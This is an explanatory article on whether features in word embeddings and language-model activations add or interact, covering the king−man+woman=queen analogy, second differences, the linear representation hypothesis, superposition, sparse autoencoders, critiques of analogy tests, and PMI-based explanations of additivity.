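# Additive and Nonlinear Feature Interactions: What "King − Man + Woman = Queen" Does and Does Not Show About Neural Representations

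## What does it mean for features to add up or to interact?

A word embedding is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that represents a word. Training sets the numbers from the contexts in which the word appears across a large body of text, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. A list of 300 numbers is also a point in a 300-dimensional space, and one can measure the distance between two such points or subtract one from the other. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that the differences between vectors can carry meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". According to *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017), Rumelhart and Abrahamson had already proposed a model of analogy in 1973 in which things are points in a space and the relation between two things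 is the difference between their points.

The natural reading of the king–queen result is that "king" consists of a royalty part and a gender part, and that the arithmetic swaps one gender part for the other. Researchers have since applied this reading to large language models. These models process text in layers, and each layer computes a new vector, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Unlike a word embedding, an activation depends on the surrounding text, so "king" has different activations in sentences about chess and about Norway. Much of interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside trained networks, starts from the assumption that activations are also sums of meaningful parts.

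A feature is a property of the input, such as gender, royalty or a positive tone, that a network is thought to represent. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function that assigns a number to every text, so the feature does not depend on any particular network. A feature is different from its feature direction, which is the vector, or list of numbers, that represents the feature in one network's activation space.

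With these terms the additive model takes one line, here in much the same form as Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, write it:

x = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ = b + Σ aᵢvᵢ

Here x is the activation, b is a constant vector that all inputs share, vᵢ is the direction for feature i, and the number aᵢ measures how strongly that feature is present. For features to add up, vᵢ must stay the same whatever other features are present. If royalty contributed one vector to male words and a different one to female words, royalty and gender would interact.

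### Four words in a table

Man, woman, king and queen fill a table with two values of gender and two of royalty. Write f for the vector that turns a male word into a female one and r for the vector that turns a commoner into a royal. If the two features add, the table looks like this:

| | male | female |
|---|---|---|
| not royal | man = b | woman = b + f |
| royal | king = b + r | queen = b + f + r |

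It follows that king − man + woman = (b + r) − b + (b + f) = b + f + r = queen.

Real word vectors do not come with b, f and r marked on them, so a test of additivity has to use the four words alone. The quantity to compute is the second difference:

queen − king − woman + man

The second difference is the female-minus-male difference among royals, minus the same difference among commoners. In the table above, it is zero because the terms cancel. Conversely, if any four vectors have a zero second difference, we can define b = man, f = woman − man and r = king − man, and rearranging gives queen = b + f + r. So for two features with two values each, a zero second difference is equivalent to additivity. If the second difference is instead a nonzero vector s, the same definitions give queen = b + f + r + s, where s belongs to the combination "female and royal" rather than to either feature.

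When the second difference is zero, the four words form the corners of a parallelogram, which is how *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) describes a linear analogy. For example, *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) codes the words as man (−1, −1), woman (−1, 1), king (1, −1) and queen (1, 1), which gives a second difference of (0, 0). If queen were at (1, 2) instead, the second difference would be (0, 1), because queen would be three units from king along the second axis, while woman is only two units from man.

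Additivity can hold trivially for a feature that is absent from the vectors. The same paper gives an example. If its constructed embeddings keep too few dimensions, man and woman land on the same point, and so do king and queen. The second difference is still zero, but the vectors no longer contain gender.

Statisticians call the second difference the interaction in a two-by-two design. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) considers trials in which patients receive drug A, drug B, both or neither. It defines the additive interaction as p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, where p₁₁ is the response rate under both drugs, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the rates under each drug alone, and p₀₀ is the rate under neither. "No interaction" means that this number is zero, so drug A changes the response rate by the same amount with or without drug B. The same formula applies to word vectors,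 with a vector in each cell instead of a rate.

Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, work out the correspondence for king, queen, man and woman. They split each word vector into the mean of all four, a gender component, a royalty component and an interaction component. The interaction component is one quarter of the second difference, with a plus sign for queen and man and a minus sign for king and woman. They conclude that linear analogies arise exactly when the interaction components are zero. The decomposition extends to any number of features. Ten two-valued features, for example, have 1,024 combinations. An additive representation of all of them needs only one constant vector and ten difference vectors, whereas with unrestricted interactions every combination can have its own vector.

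Measured vectors never give a second difference of exactly zero, so in practice the question is how large the interaction is. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports the interaction term's share of the explained variance and takes a small share as a sign that the additive model is accurate. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, and *Everyone Was Right* (2026) split language-model activations in a similar way. An interaction with a small share may still be important, since a network may rely heavily on a component that accounts for little of the variance.

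### The same numbers can add on one scale and interact on another

Take a table whose cells are the plain numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6: a baseline of 1, a first factor that raises it to 2, a second that raises it to 3, and 6 when both are present. The second difference is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, so the factors interact. But the first factor doubles whatever it finds and the second triples it, and 6 is just what doubling and tripling give. On logarithms the interaction disappears: log 6 − log 2 − log 3 + log 1 = 0. Walter and Belo give the matching definition for ratios, (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁), which here is (6 × 1) / (2 × 3) = 1, again no interaction. They also point out that the absence of interaction on one scale implies its presence on another. (The exception is the dull case in which one of the factors has no effect.)

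Language models pass from one scale to the other at their last step. A model of the kind that Trager and colleagues analyse scores each candidate next token by an inner product ⟨u, v⟩, which multiplies the matching entries of a text vector u and a token vector v and adds up the results. It then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities. If the text vector is a sum u₁ + u₂, then

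exp⟨u₁ + u₂, v⟩ = exp⟨u₁, v⟩ × exp⟨u₂, v⟩

so two contributions that add in the activation multiply the odds of one token against another. Someone who measured only probabilities could find an interaction between features that add perfectly well one step earlier.

Some interactions remain however the outcome is rescaled. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains, using measurement theory, that a transformation that preserves the order of the values can remove an interaction only if the effects keep their direction. In the cells 0, 1, 1, 0, for example, the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two features is present. Adding the first feature raises the outcome if the second is absent and lowers it if the second is present, so no order-preserving transformation can remove the interaction. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or", and it is the standard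 small example of this kind of interaction.

For activations, the relevant changes of scale are the operations that a network applies to them. A zero second difference stays zero when the network multiplies the activation vector by a fixed matrix (a linear map) or adds a constant vector. It may not stay zero after a nonlinear operation, such as the very common ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. An additive pattern at one layer may therefore be gone at the next, so anyone who claims additivity has to say where in the network it is supposed to hold.

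### Three claims that share the word "linear"

When a paper calls a representation linear, it may mean that the feature vectors add, as in the equation above, that a linear probe can read the feature, or that the computation using the features is itself linear. A linear probe is a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold, and researchers train it on examples where they know whether the feature is present. Garg and colleagues distinguish the first two meanings, which earlier work had often treated as equivalent, and Yao and colleagues argue that "linear representation" covers a family of hypotheses. Small examples are enough to show that the three claims are different.

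Features can add without being linearly readable. For example, suppose an activation is the single number x = a₁ + 2a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the values of two features, each either 0 or 1. The four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so x always identifies which features are present. A threshold at 1.5 is enough to read the second feature, which is present when x is 2 or 3. But no single threshold can read the first feature, because it is present at 1 and 3 and absent at 0 and 2.

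Probes can read two features perfectly even when the features do not add. Suppose the activation is (a₁, a₂, a₁a₂), where the third entry is 1 only when both features are present. Probes using the first and second entries read the two features without error, but the second difference is (0, 0, 1) rather than zero. Successful probes for gender and royalty would therefore not establish that the two features add.

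Now let the activation be (a₁, a₂). The feature vectors add, and probes can recover both features perfectly. Suppose the next layer has to output the exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one feature is present. A linear function of the activation has the form c + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, and its second difference is zero whatever the weights. The required outputs have a second difference of 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, so no choice of weights can produce them. Two ReLUs can produce them, since ReLU(a₁ − a₂) + ReLU(a₂ − a₁) gives 0, 1, 1, 0. The features interact in this computation even though their representation is fully additive. Evidence that a model stores features as sums is therefore not evidence that its behaviour is a sum of the features' separate effects.

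*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of the exclusive or in a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied, which was trained on records of the board game Othello. Whether the network's representation looked linear depended on the feature being probed. Linear probes for whether a disc is black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Colour is the exclusive or of ownership and whose turn it is, so a linear probe can detect little about colour in a network that stores those two features additively.

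Lee and colleagues caution that a probe can read a feature from an activation even if the rest of the network doesn't use that feature. Testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention such as steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The vector that works for steering can also differ from the weights that work for reading. For example, if the "cat" direction is (1, 0) and the "happy" direction is (1, 1), then adding cat means adding (1, 0), but reading cat without picking up happy requires the weights (1, −1), which give 1 for cat and 0 for happy.

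### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions that add. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave its most influential statement in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of small networks by the AI company Anthropic and outside co-authors. They call a representation linear "if features correspond to directions in activation space", and they represent several features present together as the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. This definition requires only the step from features to activations to be linear. They stress that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

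Two years later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), co-author Chris Olah concluded that this wording had conflated the idea that each feature is one-dimensional with the idea that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second idea more fundamental and gives it two conditions. *Composition as addition* requires that features occurring together contribute the sum of their vectors. *Intensity as scaling* requires that a stronger presence of a feature lengthen its vector without changing its direction. Under this definition, a feature may occupy several dimensions and still be linear. The king–queen square bears only on composition as addition, because gender and royalty are either on or off in it. Its four words can't show whether a "more royal" word would lie further along the same line.

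The hypothesis has a strong and a weak form, a distinction that Lee and colleagues adopt from the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith, who drew it in 2024. In the strong form, *all* features that a network uses are linear directions; in the weak form, *some* are. A single well-established counterexample would refute the strong form, and Lee and colleagues list several candidates. Many examples support the weak form, but no failure can count against it, because one can always reply that the failing feature was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose that each claim be about one named feature, at one place in one model, on one set of data. That seems right, though it turns the hypothesis into a long list of local questions, and what counts as a feature remains open, which is where Smith's own doubts begin. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the hypothesis's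 label in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a network could store no more features than its activations have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks get round this limit by superposition: they store more features than there are dimensions, on directions that are nearly but not exactly orthogonal. The sum stays a sum. What suffers is the reading. With directions of length 1 and the constant b set aside, an inner product with vᵢ gives

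⟨x, vᵢ⟩ = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ⟨vⱼ, vᵢ⟩ (summing over all j other than i)

and the last term is interference from the other features. It stays small as long as few features are active at once.

Five feature directions spaced evenly around a circle illustrate the benefit and the risk of superposition. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an inner product of 0.31. When one feature is active at strength 1, its own readout is 1, its neighbours' readouts are 0.31 and the other two are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from each readout and applying a ReLU leaves only the active feature above zero. But when two features 144 degrees apart are both active at strength 1, each has a readout of only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has a readout of 0.62. The readout is wrong even though the vectors still add exactly as the hypothesis requires. Accordingly, in experiments by Elhage and colleagues,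 superposition appeared when features were sparse (rarely active) but not when they were dense.

A high-dimensional space has room for far more features than a circle. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m features are active at a time, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to store them all and read each one linearly to within a fixed error, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If features still add but any decoding method is allowed, fewer dimensions are needed, on the order of k log(m/k), so requiring linear reading increases the number of dimensions beyond what additivity alone requires.

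Superposition also means that one cannot find the features by inspecting the coordinates of an activation one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find them. It rebuilds each activation x as

x̂ = b + Σ aⱼdⱼ, with aⱼ = ReLU(⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + cⱼ)

The vectors dⱼ form a learned dictionary, usually with far more entries than x has dimensions; one that Anthropic described in 2024 yielded 13 million. Each unit j, with its strength aⱼ and its dictionary vector dⱼ, is a latent. In the basic version, training minimises

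‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aⱼ

The squared length penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the sum of strengths, weighted by a chosen number λ, pushes most latents to zero on any given input. The equation for x̂ is the additive model again, but nobody has specified the features in advance. The training objective does not include gender or royalty, and a latent may or may not correspond to either.

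## How does king − man + woman reach queen, and what does the test show?

In real word vectors, king − man + woman does not equal queen, although people usually write the result as an equation. The arithmetic gives a point in the space where there is usually no word, so a search procedure picks a nearby word. Whether getting "queen" is evidence of additivity depends on how that search works and which words it may return.

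### The offset method

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took their vectors from a recurrent neural network, which processes text one word at a time and learns to predict the next word. They trained it on 320 million words of broadcast news, and solving analogies was no part of the training. Their procedure for completing "man is to woman as king is to …" has four steps:

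1. Scale all word vectors to length 1.
2. Subtract "man" from "woman". The difference is the offset.
3. Add the offset to "king", the start word, to get a point y.
4. Search the vocabulary for the word w with the highest cosine similarity to y.

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, cos(w, y) = ⟨w, y⟩ / (‖w‖ ‖y‖). It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it does not depend on their lengths.

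To test the method, Mikolov and colleagues generated 8,000 questions from frequent words in newspaper text. All of them concern grammar, such as "good is to better as rough is to …", "year is to years as law is to …" and "see is to saw as return is to …". Only the exact expected word counts as correct, and the vocabulary had 82,000 words, so guessing would succeed only a small fraction of a percent of the time. The best vectors, with 1,600 numbers per word, gave the correct answer to 39.6% of the questions (62.2% for verbs, 29.2% for nouns and 23.9% for adjectives). Latent semantic analysis, an older technique based on word counts, reached at most 16.5% with the same text.

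The paper's test for relations of meaning came from the 2012 SemEval competition. The task is to rank word pairs by how well they exemplify a relation, such as that between a class and one of its members (clothing and shirt). The method's rankings had a rank correlation of 0.275 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.230 for the best earlier system. The king–queen example appears in the paper's abstract as an illustration, without a score. Most later work used a larger collection, known as the Google set, which Mikolov and other colleagues published in the same year as the paper. It has 19,544 questions in 14 categories, including capitals, currencies and male–female pairs.

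### A sum of three similarities

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that the procedure has a less mysterious description. The length of y is the same for every candidate w, and all word vectors have length 1, so ranking candidates by cos(w, y) is the same as ranking them by ⟨w, king − man + woman⟩. Multiplying out the inner product gives

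cos(w, king) − cos(w, man) + cos(w, woman)

The method therefore picks a word that is similar to king and woman but dissimilar to man. Queen fits this description well, and could do so even if queen − king pointed in a rather different direction from woman − man.

Levy and Goldberg also searched for the word w for which the direction of w − king is closest to that of woman − man. This is closer to what additivity predicts, but it did much worse. With vectors trained on Wikipedia, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 14.5% on the Google set and from 54.0% to 9.3% on the 8,000 grammar questions. They explain that this search is likely to find words for something female, but not necessarily something royal. On the SemEval task, where the candidates are already related words, matching directions did better than the sum of similarities (44.8% against 38.5%). So the direction of an offset carries some information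 about the relation, but usually not enough to pick the right word out of a whole vocabulary.

The sum can go wrong when one large similarity outweighs the other two. Levy and Goldberg's example is "London is to England as Baghdad is to …". They computed the similarities below from vectors in which each entry records how strongly a word is associated with one particular neighbouring word.

| | England | London | Baghdad | Sum | Product |
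|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

The sum favours Mosul, because Mosul is so similar to Baghdad that it hardly matters that Iraq is more like England. Levy and Goldberg proposed multiplying instead:

cos(w, England) × cos(w, Baghdad) / (cos(w, London) + 0.001)

The small constant prevents division by zero. A product depends on the ratio between two similarities rather than the gap between them, and Iraq now scores highest. This rule, called 3CosMul (the original is 3CosAdd), raised accuracy on the Google set from 62.7% to 66.7% for word2vec vectors and from 45.1% to 68.2% for the neighbour-count vectors. The second result suggests that the regularities are already present in the statistics of which words occur together, and that neural training preserves them. But 3CosMul doesn't compute a predicted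 point, so its better scores are not evidence that vectors add.

Even with 3CosMul, results varied greatly between relations. The word2vec vectors gave correct answers to 76% of the questions about male and female family words but only 15% of those about currencies. Many errors repeated the same wrong word. "Fresno", for example, was the wrong answer to 82 questions about cities and states.

### The rule that bars the input words

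The formula in Mikolov and colleagues' paper allows any word as the answer. Levy and Goldberg state that the answer may not be one of the three words in the question, and the standard software applies the same restriction. For king − man + woman, the program cannot return king, man or woman.

The restriction matters because king, with a similarity of 1 to itself, is a very strong candidate. Since y is king plus the offset, its distance from king is the length of woman − man. Its distance from queen is the length of the second difference, or interaction, queen − king − woman + man. Among vectors of length 1, the one nearer to y also has the higher cosine with y, so queen beats king only if the interaction is shorter than the offset. This requirement is lenient, since an interaction nine tenths as long as the gender offset would still meet it, and the exclusion rule removes even that requirement.

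An example with four made-up vectors shows how much interaction the test can tolerate:

man = (1, 0, 0, 0)
woman = (1, 2, 0, 0)
king = (1, 0, 3, 0)
queen = (1, 2, 3, t)

The second entry is for gender and the third for royalty. The fourth is nonzero only for queen, so the second difference is (0, 0, 0, t), where t is the size of the interaction. The predicted point is (1, 2, 3, 0) for any t. Its cosine with king is 0.845, and its cosines with woman and man are lower.

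| t | Cosine with queen | Cosine with king | Nearest word | Answer under the exclusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.845 | queen | queen |
| 1 | 0.966 | 0.845 | queen | queen |
| 2 | 0.882 | 0.845 | queen | queen |
| 3 | 0.780 | 0.845 | king | queen |

At t = 2 the interaction is as long as the gender offset, and queen − king is at 45 degrees to woman − man, yet queen is still the nearest word. At t = 3 the interaction is as long as the whole royalty component. King is now the nearest word, and the answer is queen only because the rule excludes king. If the vocabulary held only these four words, the answer would be queen at any t. In a real vocabulary, some other word would become the answer once t was large enough.

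The example omits the method's first step, which scales each vector to length 1. With scaling, queen still scores higher than king at t = 3, by 0.692 to 0.623, and king overtakes it only at about t = 3.8. But scaling is nonlinear and creates an interaction of its own. At t = 0 the original four vectors are perfectly additive, but after scaling their second difference has length 0.64.

In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) tested the method on real vectors, using the Google set without the exclusion rule. The nearest word to the predicted point was the start word (king, in our example) in 93% of cases and the word in woman's position in another 5%. If the vectors have length 1, the interaction was longer than the offset in at least 93% of the questions. Linzen grants that a person solving the puzzle would also skip the words in the question, but argues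 that a success that depends on this shortcut is poor evidence about how the vectors are arranged.

*Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) repeated the comparison with Google's widely used word2vec vectors, trained on news text. Allowing the input words as answers reduced the accuracy of 3CosAdd from 0.74 to 0.21 and that of 3CosMul from 0.75 to 0.47. The results then usually took the form "man is to king as woman is to king".

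Nissim and colleagues are mainly concerned with the use of analogies as evidence of social bias. With the exclusion rule, the method completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …" with "homemaker", and "he is to doctor as she is to …" with "nurse". Without the rule, the answers are "computer programmer" and "doctor". These unbiased answers were the nearest ones, but the rule prevented the software from returning them. Nissim and colleagues accept that word embeddings contain human biases, for which there is other evidence, but they consider analogies a poor way to detect them. They also show how much the findings depend on which answers researchers choose to report. In the first version of a 2019 paper on bias, Manzini and colleagues accidentally ran one of their queries the wrong way round. They still found an apparently biased answer by looking further down the list of candidates,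 although the analogy they reported was the opposite of the one the vectors had produced.

### Baselines that ignore the relation

Even with the exclusion rule, some correct answers may not depend on the offset. "Screaming" is probably one of the closest words to "scream", so almost any small step away from "scream" will lead to it. Linzen measured this effect by comparing the offset method with simpler ones that leave out part of the question.

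On one set of word2vec vectors, the full method scored 60% overall. Dropping "man" and looking for a word close to both "woman" and "king" scored 31%. Dropping "woman" as well and returning the nearest neighbour of "king" scored 24%. So about half of the full method's score was available without computing an offset, although the full method beat these baselines in every category. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone scored 70%, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it, which should lead away from the answer, still scored 45%. A high score on plurals may mean only that singular and plural forms have similar vectors.

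Comparing overall scores can therefore be misleading. Another set of vectors, trained with a narrower window of surrounding words, scored 53%, but the baselines scored only 11% and 12% with them. By Linzen's reasoning, the vectors with the lowest score provided the most evidence of consistent offsets.

He also reversed the questions. If the relation between a capital and its country is one constant vector, the same vector with its sign changed should lead from the country to the capital. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, and from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals. It fell from 69% to 17% for American cities and states, and part of the reason must be that many cities share a state. Across categories, the changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with those of the nearest-neighbour baseline, which uses no offset.

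### Harder questions and more distant words

The Google set is also comparatively easy. In 2016 Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka published the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Combining every pair with every other pair from the same relation gives 98,000 questions. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) reports that GloVe, another popular set of word vectors, scored about 75% on the Google set but under 30% on BATS. These two scores come from separate papers, so they may differ for reasons other than the questions. However, *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) also found a low average for GloVe, 29%. It scored 64.5% on inflections such as plurals and verb tenses, 28.1% on facts about the world, 16.7% on derived words such as "happiness", and 8.0% on dictionary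 relations such as synonyms and opposites.

Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy falls steadily as the target word gets farther from the start word. In nearly 40% of the questions answered correctly, the target was among the ten nearest neighbours of the start word, while in over 40% of those answered incorrectly, it was not among the nearest 90. This is a problem for the additive reading, because if the offset were constant, adding it to king would reach queen however far apart the two words were.

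They also kept "marry" as the start word and "remarry" as the target, and varied the pair that supplied the offset. Each pair was a verb and the same verb with "re-". Of the ten pairs they list, only "apply" and "reapply" gave the right answer. "Tell" and "retell" led to "betrothed", "acquire" and "reacquire" to "fiancée", and "adjust" and "readjust" to "marrying". Because the start word and target stayed the same, the distance between them cannot explain the different results. The offsets must vary from verb to verb, even for a prefix with as regular a meaning as "re-".

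Rogers and colleagues think that part of the trouble comes from ambiguous relations, rather than from imperfect vectors or noisy text alone. The answer to "Trout is to river as lion is to …" could be "den", "savanna" or even "zoo", depending on how one interprets the relation between trout and river.

### Do human judgements form parallelograms?

The parallelogram began as a theory of how people think, so researchers can also test it on people. In the theory, the closer the difference vectors of two word pairs are, the more analogous the pairs are. In a vector space, the distance between two difference vectors is the same in either order, and if one vector is close to a second and the second is close to a third, the first and third can't be very far apart.

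*Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* shows that human judgements break both rules. In one experiment, participants saw two word pairs, one after the other, and rated how similar their relations were on a scale from 1 to 7. The order made a statistically significant difference for 77 of 500 comparisons, where chance would produce about 25. The mean rating was 4.76 when "angry : smile" came before "exhausted : run", and 2.36 in the opposite order. The order probably matters because people settle on one relation for the first pair and then look for it in the second. Someone who sees "angry : smile" first may think of something people avoid doing in that state, which also fits "exhausted : run". Someone who sees "exhausted : run" first may think of running as the cause of exhaustion, but smiling does not cause anger.

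Another experiment used sets of three word pairs, such as "nurse : patient", "mother : baby" and "frog : tadpole". People accepted the analogies between the first and second pairs and between the second and third, with mean ratings of 5.44 and 5.43 across all sets, but rated the analogy between the first and third only 2.99. Mothers care for babies as nurses care for patients, and babies grow up as tadpoles do. Under the parallelogram model, the difference vector for "mother : baby" would have to be close to those for the other two pairs, even though those two are far from each other. Training the vectors better cannot remove this conflict. It counts against the parallelogram as a full account of human analogy, although gender and royalty could still add in word vectors.

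Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, partly defend the theory. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths had found in 2020 that when people complete analogies freely, simple rules such as "choose a word similar to the start word" predict the whole range of their answers better than the parallelogram does. Liu and colleagues suspected that this was because people are not very good at producing analogies. They gave the same 846 problems to six large language models and asked 390 people to rate a selection of the human and machine answers. The raters preferred the answers of five of the six models to the human ones, by 0.08 to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The models' answers also fitted parallelograms in GloVe's vector space better than the human answers did.

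The advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answer from each side, so it came mostly from poor, uncommon human answers. Even among the most common answers, people preferred those that fitted the parallelogram better. Liu and colleagues conclude that the parallelogram describes how people evaluate analogies rather than how they produce them. The order effects show that it doesn't fully describe evaluation either, though a model can miss such effects and still predict average ratings fairly well. The parallelograms here are in GloVe's vectors, not in the language models' own activations.

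### How parallel are the offsets?

The offset method can also miss relations that are recoverable from the same vectors, as Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka showed in 2016. Their method, LRCos, uses many example pairs instead of one. It trains a classifier to recognise the target class from examples such as "sister", "wife" and "woman", then looks for a word that belongs to this class and is close to "king". When Rogers and colleagues ran LRCos on BATS, it was much more accurate than 3CosAdd and 3CosMul, and it did just as well without the exclusion rule. It did worse on distant targets, and it cannot handle relations such as synonymy, where the target words form no class of their own. LRCos shows that a classifier can read the relevant features from the vectors, which it could do even if those features did not add.

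Fournier and colleagues measured the offsets directly. With o for the offset woman − man and o′ for queen − king, they split the score of the correct answer into three parts (leaving out a common scaling factor):

⟨king, queen⟩ + ⟨o, o′⟩ + ⟨o, king⟩

Only ⟨o, o′⟩ measures whether the two offsets are parallel. In word2vec vectors it was positive on average for all 40 BATS relations, but almost always smaller than the similarity between the start word and the target (⟨king, queen⟩ in this example).

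Rogers and colleagues had supposed that when the start word is allowed as an answer, the test returns it because the offset is too short to move the predicted point away from king. Fournier and colleagues found that offsets are actually about as long as the word vectors themselves. The predicted point is far from king but even farther from every other word.

How parallel would offsets have to be to count as a regularity? Some parallelism arises for an uninteresting reason. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, then every line from a country to a capital runs in roughly the same direction, including the line from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared the true offsets with shuffled ones, which connect each start word to the wrong target. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two true offsets, picked at random,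 are more parallel than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 is chance level. These are their results for word2vec:

| Relations in BATS | Accuracy with exclusion rule | Accuracy without it | Mean cosine, true offsets | Mean cosine, shuffled offsets | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.686 | 0.099 | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derived words | 0.158 | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
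| World knowledge | 0.198 | 0.203 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Dictionary relations | 0.063 | 0.006 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Pairing consistency is above chance in all four groups, and for inflection it is far above. The regularity that Mikolov and colleagues reported does exist. For world knowledge, however, the shuffled offsets are nearly as parallel as the true ones, so most of the apparent regularity comes from the regions in which the words lie. BATS counts male–female pairs such as "actor" and "actress" as world knowledge, although the group's average need not hold for gender in particular. (World knowledge is also the one group where the exclusion rule does not help. It includes questions such as "snow is to white as sugar is to …", whose correct answer is an input word.)

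The cosines also indicate how large the interactions are. Two equally long offsets with a cosine of 0.295 are about 73 degrees apart, and their difference (the second difference) is about 1.2 times as long as either offset. This explains why the start word is usually the top result without the exclusion rule, even for inflections. Averaging the 50 offsets of a relation gives the part they share. At a mean cosine of 0.295, and with all offsets scaled to length 1, this shared part accounts for about 30% of their squared length, and the other 70% differs from pair to pair.

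The standard test can also rank embeddings in the wrong order. Numberbatch, a set of vectors built from a database of general knowledge as well as text, had the highest pairing consistency for inflections (0.924), but its accuracy on the standard test was 0.360, about half that of word2vec.

Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, describe the parallelism as weak but above chance, with offsets closer to orthogonal than to parallel. They warn that a theory built to explain success on the standard test may explain why related words have similar vectors but leave the parallel offsets unexplained.

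## Why would word vectors be additive in the first place?

Word2vec is trained on pairs of words that occur near each other, and nothing in its training rewards parallel offsets between analogous word pairs. Yet some parallelism remains after every correction to the analogy test, so it presumably comes from regularities in the text. Most explanations are based on regularities in how often words occur together.

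### How a logarithm turns products into sums

Take a word w and a context word c, meaning a word within a few positions of w. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] = log [p(c | w) / p(c)]

Here p(w, c) is the probability that a random pair of neighbouring words is w and c, p(c | w) is the probability that a neighbour of w is c, and p(c) is the overall frequency of c. PMI is zero if c is as common near w as anywhere else, positive if it is more common there, and negative if it is rarer.

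Most of the theories deal with the version of word2vec called skip-gram with negative sampling. It gives every word two vectors, w for when it is the central word and c for when it is a neighbour. For each real pair in the text, the program draws k random pairs, typically 5 to 20. Training adjusts the vectors to make the inner product ⟨w, c⟩ separate real pairs from random ones as well as possible.

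In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg worked out which inner products are best for this task. The pair (w, c) turns up among the real pairs at a rate of p(w, c) and among the random ones at a rate of k p(w) p(c). The odds that such a pair is real are the ratio of these two rates. Since the model treats ⟨w, c⟩ as the logarithm of those odds, the optimum is

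⟨w, c⟩ = PMI(w, c) − log k

PMI values can be arranged in a table with a row for every word and a column for every context word. Skip-gram approximates this table, with log k subtracted from every entry, as the product of two much narrower tables, one of word vectors and one of context vectors. This is matrix factorisation, and it is implicit because the program never builds the large table.

The fit is only approximate. Allen (2022) notes in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* that an exact fit would typically need one dimension per word, often more than 100,000 in total, but word vectors have 100 to 1,000. The standard software also alters the frequencies at which it draws random words and gives closer neighbours more weight.

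Suppose for now that the fit is exact. The inner product of the second difference with any context vector is then

⟨queen − king − woman + man, c⟩ = log [p(c | queen) p(c | man) / (p(c | king) p(c | woman))]

The terms log k and log p(c) cancel because each occurs twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign. The result depends only on how often c occurs near each of the four words.

Suppose that each attribute of a word multiplies the frequency of c by a fixed factor. Being female multiplies it by F, being royal by R, and being both by F × R. The logarithm turns this product into the sum log F + log R, so the second difference is zero. The table shows invented values of p(c | w) / p(c) for three context words.

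| Context word | man | woman | king | queen | Second difference of the ratios | Second difference of their logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| throne | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| gown | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 7.5 | 0 |
| bee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 19 | log 20 ≈ 3.0 |

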